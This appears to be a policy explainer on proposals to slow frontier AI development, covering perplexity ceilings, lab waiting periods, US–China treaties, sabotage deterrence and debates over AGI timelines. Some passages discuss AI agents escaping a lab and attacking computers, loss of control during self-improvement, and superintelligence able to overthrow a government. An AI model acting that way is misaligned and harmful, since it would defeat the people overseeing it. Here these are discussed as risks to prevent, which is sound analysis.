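OpenAI measures its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5's loss on this code was about 0.99, and models began to resolve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. A regulator would therefore have to set limits within a narrow range, without knowing in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

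Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, because it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. According to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Kaplan used. Kaplan warned that if labs could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each lab also measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare figures across labs.

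The history of OpenAI's models supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level would have let through nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between. (The comparison may be a little off, because OpenAI changed the way it splits text into fragments during that period.)

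A partial slowdown could still be useful. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers the model learned in training. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier. If the same holds for the leading labs, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. A ceiling is supposed to do more than that, but many supporters of pacing would gladly accept it.

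As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each lab would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. The larger difference may be over who does the checking. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan wants evaluators inside the labs.

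### Why slow down and still restrict China?

Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are too great to forgo, and that it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt the last point. His first reason alone would rule out an American pause that China did not join.

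This is also why Amodei wants tighter export controls. By Parekh's account, he thinks the American labs are usually only a few months apart and their lead over China is seldom more than six to twelve months. Slowing down uses up some of that lead, and a waiting period would use up more with every new model. China will draw level unless the lead is replenished, which Anthropic hopes to do through export controls that protect the American advantage in compute. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten those controls.

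Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, gave the Trump administration's view in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei answers that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is plausible for a delay of weeks, but the year or two he would like depends on chip controls working much better than they have so far, or on China slowing down too. He also wants talks with Beijing, and welcomed the White House's move to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But it is difficult to ask China to trust a safety agreement while trying to cut off its chips, and each aim may undermine the other.

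### Can competing companies slow down together?

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Their public agreement in September did not provide that assurance, but a law would, because it would bind every lab at once, and embedded evaluators could confirm that each was complying.

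Amodei also thinks setting a good example can help persuade competitors to adopt safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He calls this strategy a "race to the top", and admits it works best for the leading company, whose success also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the influence doesn't justify the speedup, because Anthropic's standards are still far too low for superintelligence. The recruiting story is believable for practices that are easy to adopt, but there is less reason to think the same approach would persuade a competitor to leave its best model idle for two months.

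The labs can't simply sign a private contract to slow down, either. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to delay better products could look like such a restriction. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI's plan may reduce the problem, since each lab would adopt its limits individually, but companies that discussed those limits beforehand might still face antitrust claims. Legislation would solve the problem most cleanly. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want an AI bill, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to be unreceptive.

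Shareholders are another source of pressure. AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list at valuations above a trillion dollars. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. Anthropic went ahead in November, and its shares briefly dipped below the offer price of $83. They then rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the waiting period and the training delay. Investors evidently didn't panic over a delay of weeks, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would treat a company that fell a full model generation behind.

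### Who gains from a slower pace?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dissented from the September call for pacing, which the heads of the major labs supported. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest, since slower development could reduce demand for its chips and the tighter export controls that Amodei wants would close off customers abroad. Supporters of pacing can fairly point this out, but it isn't enough to dismiss Huang's view, because the labs have interests too.

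Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote in September that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. OpenAI can be accused of this because of its 2025 request to override state AI laws and Brockman's part in Leading the Future. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. But the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed.

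The labs can reply that they have made real sacrifices. OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing its perplexity figures, and Altman and Brockman say the company hurt its competitive position by pausing training and evaluation of its top models in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted to use regulation to protect itself would ask for the opposite on both points.

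The design of the rules matters more than anyone's sincerity. A ceiling hurts the leader most, because it holds back whoever reaches it first and gives followers time to catch up. Licensed testing and permanent evaluators instead favor rich companies, which can afford them more easily than newcomers can. Amodei limits his rules to companies at or near the frontier, which protects small firms, but a challenger would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a threat to the leaders.

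## The case for an agreement with China before going further

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger from AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects the work to take many years. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. If he is right, the US can't get the time it needs unless China slows down too.

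People who want an agreement often accept that AGI is near and will be very powerful. They think this makes racing self-defeating, because a country that hurries is more likely to lose control of what it builds and would then gain nothing from building it first.

### Why winning might not help

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is a bad bet even for a country that cares only about itself. They argue this while accepting most of the case for racing, including the claim that AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage.

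Racing leaves less time for safety research at every stage. Suppose researchers normally have a year with each model before a better one replaces it. They can spend that year studying how the model goes wrong and using it to help make its successor safe. If racing doubles the pace, they get only six months with each. Supporters of speed reply that safety researchers need advanced models to work on. That may be a reason to keep building better models, but it doesn't justify giving researchers less time with each one.

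Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour. A test is of little use if the lab has too much to lose by stopping when a model fails it.

Even an AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted would create other dangers. The owners might use it to seize power, or a rival might start a war to stop them from finishing it. People might also hand over more and more decisions to AI because anyone who refused would fall behind. Preventing these outcomes takes laws and international agreements, and better AI does not make legislatures work much faster.

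Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question the decisive advantage. An AI at level 30 might dominate a country stuck at level 15 but not one at level 29. Staying far ahead would be hard because rivals can steal models. They put AI companies' security in 2025 at two or three on a five-point scale, where only a five would stop the most determined state hackers. A fast takeoff might open a wide gap, but people would also find it hardest to stay in control during one.

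They start from the prisoner's dilemma behind the case for racing and change one payoff at each step:

| Outcome for one country | The case for racing | Count the dangers of a race | Doubt the decisive advantage | Add the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

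Racing is still the better choice after the first change. By the last column, each side does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but could each catch a hare alone. If the final numbers are taken literally, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than one in three. The exact threshold means little, since only the order of the numbers matters, but the calculation shows why inspections would help. They would give each side reason to think the other more likely to hold back.

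As presented, the argument relies mostly on its last step, and the rise from 3 to 5 is a judgement about how much cooperation would help. The argument could do without that step if a country racing alone also risked losing control of its AI, as in the earlier variation on the prisoner's dilemma, because each country would then already do better to show restraint when the other did.

Rendall and colleagues, who include Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, pay more attention to war. Governments can't measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A government might even risk attacking a nuclear power's data centres, which is hard to imagine in ordinary times, if it saw the other side's AI rapidly improving itself and expected permanent defeat. Taiwan, over which the two countries could already go to war, also supplies much of the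 world's advanced chips.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to win first and negotiate afterwards. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes both that China would not attack while it still could and that an American government would still care about safety once it had won.

### Pause first, then negotiate

Lifland wants the US to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would gain some time and show China that the US was serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, either under Plan A, which the AI Futures Project set out in *AI 2040* in July 2026, or under a stricter draft treaty that Lifland calls Plan S.

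Plan B applies only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race to superintelligence whatever happens. American labs would then resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the US tried to slow China down. The aim of all these plans is to prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten humanity's survival until people know with high confidence how to make it safe.

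Plan B resembles what Amodei wants now, though he also supports global agreements that governments can verify. Lifland welcomes Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days and would make it longer. According to the AI Futures Project's model, a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. Even if those estimates are several times too low, the delay would fall far short of the years Lifland thinks necessary.

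### The draft treaty

A few people were drafting treaties before most governments took superintelligence seriously. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Plan S is a much more detailed proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

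The US and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both the US and China paused but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere.

The treaty would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

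- **Above 10²⁴ operations:** forbidden.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴:** allowed with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²²:** allowed without either.

These limits are low enough that the treaty would have forbidden training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models.

To check compliance, the members would first have to find the world's AI chips. Intelligence agencies and police would use supply-chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power outside a monitored facility than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the forbidden scale.

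Inspectors inside the monitored facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need continuous physical access at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking, allowing fewer inspections.

Limiting chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations could match what now takes 10²⁴. The treaty would therefore also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify. Governments would monitor researchers through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring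 is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success going back years, though they leave the exact conditions open.

### Three reasons for doubt

**Cheating may be hard to detect.** Large data centres are easier to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Existing chips are harder to account for, and each side will suspect the other of hiding some, so Scher and colleagues want governments to search for them instead of relying on voluntary declarations.

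Research is even harder to monitor, since a new algorithm can fit in somebody's head or on a laptop. Few people have the skills to do this research, but that helps inspectors less if AI can do much of the work. Scher and colleagues warned in November 2025 that once AI could substantially automate its own development, a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections. OpenAI announced its automated research intern ten months later, so the draft treaty may already need those controls.

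Rendall and colleagues doubt that limits on AI's capabilities could hold indefinitely, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in safety research that countries do together, or do alone and then share. During the Cold War, the US gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The US didn't need to trust Moscow to benefit from better Soviet locks. Countries could likewise benefit from sharing AI safety research without trusting each other, though sharing it would not slow AI development.

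Scher and colleagues admit that the US would lose its technological lead under their treaty, but think a race would be worse. Lifland's plan adds a risk because the US would pause before reaching any agreement. The first US–Soviet talks on limiting strategic nuclear weapons lasted two and a half years. If China kept developing AI for even six months of that pause, the US might have little or no lead left when it turned to Plan B.

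How much that matters depends on how long safety work will take. If it takes many years, the lead is too short anyway, so it makes sense to give it up for a chance of an agreement. If Amodei is right that a year or two would help greatly, the lead is much more valuable and the US should be slower to give it up.

**An authoritarian state may not keep its word.** The draft treaty does not require much trust, since the US and China would each collect their own evidence about the other. Self-interest might also help, because a government that cheats and then loses control of its AI would be harmed too. But a government confident that it could control superintelligence would not be deterred by that risk, and would see cheating as a way to win.

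The US and China doubt each other. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) says in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem. Beijing could reasonably point out that the US left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after agreeing to it.

Some people also worry that tracking AI chips and researchers would give governments dangerous powers at home. Scher and colleagues accept this risk. They reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people at a private company might control superintelligence.

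### Restraint by threat of sabotage

Another way to restrain a rival is to threaten to wreck its project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed this under the name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, a country that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only as a last resort. If every country expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence.

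The attraction is that nobody has to sign anything. Governments also already have many of the tools, and fear of a rival's superintelligence gives them a reason to use them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves more study, but they point to several weaknesses:

- Cyberattacks may stop working as labs improve their security. Only missiles would then be left, and firing them at a nuclear power could start a nuclear war.
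- A country might attack by mistake. If labs hide their work, a rival could wrongly believe that a data centre was training a dangerous model.
- Both sides must believe in the threat before it can deter anyone. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't expect an attack.
- Algorithms and chips would keep improving. Eventually nobody would need a large data centre that others could target.

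Sabotage could therefore delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it permanently. An agreement would give both sides something useful to do with the delay, and inspections would reduce the risk of attacking by mistake. The two approaches also overlap, because Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules, but would let members disrupt its work if those failed.

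### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The two governments held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term in September, shortly before Xi came to Washington for a three-day summit.

On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"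 dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

A hotline could help if AI agents escaped from a lab in one country and attacked computers in the other, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds. Scher and colleagues expect a treaty to grow out of small confidence-building measures, so supporters of one can fairly count a hotline as a start.

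Trump ruled out going much further on the same day. He told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes", and likened warnings about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes. Asked about working with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He treated the American lead as a reason not to cooperate, whereas Anthropic had predicted in May that a large lead would make safety talks go better.

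The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to cooperate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and rejected global rules, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

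## The case that AGI is further off and adoption decides the contest

Racing, pacing and an agreement with China are all responses to the forecast that AGI will arrive within a few years and upset the balance of power. Some people think AGI will take longer. Others think a country's strength will depend on how widely its firms, hospitals and armed forces use AI, whatever its best lab has built. Neither claim implies the other, though people often treat them as one. AGI could arrive in 2045 and still give its first owner a decisive advantage, or it could arrive next year and take decades to change most people's work.

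Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is further off. Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that adoption will decide the contest, and his argument doesn't depend on AGI being far off. In March 2024 he told an audience at Stanford that AI might pass any human test within five years, which some people would count as AGI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, held both views. He argued that August that the leading models were bunching together, when a rapid takeoff should have left one far ahead, and he judged American success largely by its share of the world market.

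The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the date a lab builds AGI matters much less than most people suppose, because the slow part, adoption, comes afterwards. Their view doesn't fit neatly under either heading.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

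They divide the path from the lab to the economy into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn what the products are good for, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. They expect the last stage to take decades. In the July 2026 keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan gives the example of the electric factory. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had realised that electricity could go wherever they needed it and had rearranged the building, the jobs and the training around that.

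Early figures on AI use fit this picture. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, cited an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. The estimate is now old, and use has surely grown, but it shows that many people can try a technology without it changing their work much.

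One obstacle is reliability. An agent (an AI that carries out tasks by itself) with 70% accuracy might succeed on the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail at random three times in ten, whatever the task, and so complete five tasks in a row only 17% of the time. Narayanan found that the benchmarks his team examined didn't distinguish between these cases. His team measured models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

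Another obstacle is that AI speeds up only part of a job. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, testing it, maintaining it and taking responsibility for it. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the whole job takes about 70% as long as before. Even instant coding would raise an engineer's output by at most 50%, unless AI also took over the other two thirds.

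This argument does not depend on the models being bad. Narayanan and Kapoor gained many new readers when GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, but they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone won over by that disappointment might have misunderstood their thesis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan said they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. *The missing quadrant* announced STABL, a new research organisation that would study what holds up AI's effects and how to remove the obstacles worth removing. For example, if AI finds drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years, so STABL would study how to speed up trials without making them less safe.

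The history of electricity is good evidence about how hospitals and law firms will adopt AI, but weaker evidence about AI labs, which are young companies full of programmers and want to reorganise around their own product as fast as they can. A lab can use its current model to build a better one without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. Hackers don't wait for institutions to adapt either. So AI could remain a normal technology for most of the economy while progress inside a few companies was very abnormal, and the case for a short timeline is mostly about those companies.

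### The exception for self-improvement

Narayanan accepts part of this. He told the July conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible one. But he doubts that a lab which achieves it will go straight on to superintelligence.

His first reason is that the phrase covers very different things. An AI might generate thousands of small changes to a model's design, test them automatically and keep the ones that work. Software has done simple versions of that for years. At the other extreme, AI might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas feed into the field. A company could announce that it had automated the search for small changes and leave everyone believing it had replaced human creativity.

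He also thinks AI improves much faster on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Speed and efficiency are easy to check, so self-improvement may raise them a lot, but nobody has a good test for creativity. Kapoor and colleagues report that when they asked frontier agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which is worth doing because a result like this goes out of date in months.

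In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart of how much of its own research work AI was doing. Narayanan replied that handing over tasks is not the same as automating a whole process, and that even automating the process need not bring faster progress. He expects AI to do the tasks that people can specify clearly, leaving people with the work between tasks that is hard to write down. He thinks keeping humans in the process this way is good for safety because it gives them chances to supervise. A fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people, would remove those chances. Narayanan therefore thinks the closed loop is a better target for regulation than compute thresholds or superintelligence itself.

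Although this leading sceptic and Amodei disagree about how near the danger is, they would regulate much the same activity. Amodei's proposed waiting period also applies to using a new model to build the next one.

Since July, AI's progress in mathematics has made Narayanan's point about creativity harder to defend, because finding a hard proof takes invention even though checking it doesn't. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030, after watching its progress in fields with checkable answers. Narayanan can still reply that a mathematician usually starts with a clear question, whereas much of the skill in research is choosing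 one. The disagreement then depends on how much of AI research resembles proving a theorem. A good part of it does, since a researcher can often train a small model and see within days whether an idea helped.

### Erdil's later date

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which Patel hosted on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, though in the conversation itself he said 10 to 20% over three years. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, put the chance of such an explosion above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027.

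Their main disagreement is over a software-only singularity, in which recursive self-improvement continues on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. For this to produce something like ten years of progress in six months, the gains would have to continue through many orders of magnitude. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect that.

The bottlenecks matter because of what happens to the time between improvements. Suppose the first doubling of a lab's research efficiency takes six months:

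- If each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, four doublings take about 16 months. Any number of further doublings would fit within 24 months, until some physical limit intervened.
- If each takes a quarter longer than the one before, because the easy ideas have gone and experiments must still queue for the same chips, four doublings take almost three years and the fifth takes more than a year by itself.

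In both cases AI is improving itself, but only the first is an explosion. A speedup measured in one year can't by itself show which case the labs are in, because that depends on whether the next speedup is easier or harder to get. Others have reached conclusions like Erdil's. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) argued in March that self-improvement was real but would not bring a fast takeoff, and *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), by the futurist Ramez Naam, made a sceptical case in September.

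Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He has also shortened his timeline since April 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu said on Patel's podcast that AGI was about three decades away. AGI and full automation aren't quite the same milestone, but if they are close, his estimate moved about 15 years earlier in 19 months.

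A median of 2040 is also a poor reason to relax if it comes with a 20% chance of an explosion within about two years. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a workable plan either way, and that the US should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a global treaty. They differed on timing, since Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

### Winning by using AI

The second claim is that a country's gain from AI depends on how much its workers use it as well as on how capable it is. Suppose one country's AI saves 30% of the time on each task it handles, and workers use it for a tenth of all work. It frees 3% of their time. If a rival's weaker AI saves only 20% but workers use it for three tenths of all work, it frees 6%, twice as much.

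Alvin Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, accepts that competition with China is real, but in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* he questions whether AGI is a finish line that gives whoever crosses it first a permanent advantage. Washington has paired "maximum acceleration" at home with "maximum denial" of chips to Beijing, and Graylin fears that this could produce outcomes far worse than the threat it is meant to answer. A Brookings Institution discussion led by Hass (2026), *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, also found the race framing too simple, since private money drives American AI and state planning drives China's. Kyle Chan, one of Hass's guests, had testified to a House committee in April about the two countries' AI strategies (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

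Critics of the American approach point to manufacturing. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that the US became powerful in the twentieth century because it made what it invented. Engineers solved problems that came up in factories, and the solutions led to better products. Much of that learning moved to Asia along with the factories. An essay in *American Affairs* adds that China became a peer competitor in other industries by selling good-enough products very cheaply, and that Americans who compare only benchmarks, data centres and AGI dates may miss the same thing happening in AI.

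This doesn't establish that China is winning at adoption. The Stimson article cites an MIT finding that 95% of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss. But that finding dates from 2025, before agents could do anything like a full day's software work, and a low American figure isn't evidence about the Chinese one. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points to American strengths. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure market, while China's low use of cloud computing makes it harder to upgrade software across many firms at once. China may have the advantage in factories and the US in offices, so which country is ahead could depend on where AI turns out to be most useful.

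Huang and Sacks apply the idea of adoption to chips. They argue that programmers who learn on Nvidia's chips write software for them, which gives their employers a reason to keep buying, and that each sale helps pay for the next generation of chips. If the US refuses to sell, those customers will go to Huawei and fund its improvements instead. Hass's discussion lends some support to the worry about Huawei, concluding that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to redouble their efforts to make their own chips.

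Market share takes years to turn into power, so the argument is much stronger if AGI is further off. It also omits the difference between selling chips to a hospital in Jakarta and selling them to a Chinese frontier lab. Both sales increase adoption, but only the lab would use the chips to catch up with American models. Someone could therefore accept everything Huang says about Indonesia and still oppose selling advanced chips to DeepSeek.

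The whole view also has a limit, because adoption is, as Asia Times puts it, "adoption of something", and somebody has to invent it first. A country that relies on copying may adopt quickly and still remain a step behind. If one of those steps is AI that can break into most computer systems, being second could be very damaging even for a country with excellent factories. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and also wants the US to lead in adoption, so one can believe that adoption matters and still expect short timelines.

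### What labs and governments would do

If AGI is further off, it is riskier for a lab to spend as if enormous revenue were two or three years away. Chips age quickly, so a company that buys too many too early may have to replace them before customers arrive. It would do better to expand in step with demand and work harder on making its products dependable. Narayanan suggests building separate agents for automation and for collaboration, because a bank wants the same correct answer every time, while a novelist may want something unexpected.

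Governments would also invest differently. Transmission lines that would be finished too late for AGI in 2028 would be worth building for AGI in 2040. China added 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Asia Times, and that electricity will be useful whenever AGI comes. Training workers, updating professional rules and getting AI into public services also bring benefits slowly, and would become much more urgent than extending the lead over DeepSeek by another two months.

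Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a safety policy of resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping them from people who would misuse them or on aligning every model. Defenders would instead fix vulnerable software, protect infrastructure and plan how to recover from attacks.

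They also want better evidence about how fast AI is advancing, which requires labs to be less secretive. Here they disagree with people who expect AGI soon. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that labs should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, Christiano argued, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and the American labs would no longer be able to slow down. The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because labs could publish far more measurements while guarding their algorithms and weights more closely. Anthropic's chart, for example, showed outsiders a good deal about automation without revealing how to train a model.

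### What each mistake would cost

Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, there will be superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. If that happens, a government that had planned for the 2040s would have no rules for self-improving AI, no way to check what labs were doing and no agreement with China. It might never get another chance to put these in place. If a government prepares for 2028 and superintelligence doesn't arrive, it has wasted money and some goodwill. That is the best reason for people with long timelines to prepare for short ones.

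Some made-up numbers show how far the reasoning goes. Say that an early AGI would do 100 units of harm to an unprepared country, that preparing would prevent all of it, and that the preparations cost 20 units if AGI turns out to be late. With a 20% chance of early AGI, not preparing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and preparing costs 0.8 × 20 = 16. Preparing is slightly better. At a 10% chance the costs are 10 and 18, so it is clearly worse. In general, if *C* is the harm prevented and *c* is the cost of a false alarm, preparing is worthwhile when

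*p* > *c* / (*c* + *C*)

where *p* is the chance of early AGI. Here the threshold is about 17%, which falls inside Erdil's range of 10 to 20%. With preparations that cost only 5 units, it would drop below 5%, and Erdil should favour them without hesitation.

The calculation assumes that the preparations work. If they prevented only half the harm, the 20-unit version would have an expected loss of 26 at a 20% chance of early AGI, and doing nothing would be better. This assumption matters because racing, pacing and pausing are all ways to prepare for early AGI. The danger of being unprepared can't justify racing if racing makes loss of control more likely. People who use the asymmetry to argue for speed need to show that speed reduces the harm.

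In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal, according to a critic's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. The critic concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but thinks AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

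Rushing towards AGI when it isn't close could do harm in so many areas that the total is easy to underestimate. Investors could lose much of the hundreds of billions they have put into data centres. States could lose the power to regulate AI for the sake of winning the race. China might build its own chip industry sooner, and might be less willing to negotiate when AGI did approach. The public might also stop listening to warnings. Narayanan describes individuals making a similar mistake when they hurry to get rich before AI replaces them and miss the best years for learning to work with it. A country can miss those years too if it puts its money and political attention into reaching AGI and neglects its schools, hospitals and small firms.

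Some measures do well whichever date is right:

| Measure | If AGI arrives by 2030 | If AGI arrives after 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in labs | Could give early warning of a closed loop | Cheap, and improves the evidence |
| Fixing vulnerable software | Weakens attacks by stronger AI | Still stops ordinary hackers |
| New power lines | Mostly too late to help | Useful to the whole economy |
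| Cutting off China's chips | May preserve a lead when it matters most | Gives Huawei customers and time to improve |
| Skipping safety tests for speed | Makes loss of control more likely | Harms users for a lead that soon expires |
| A long pause starting now | Gains time for safety work | Delays benefits and may use up support for a later pause |

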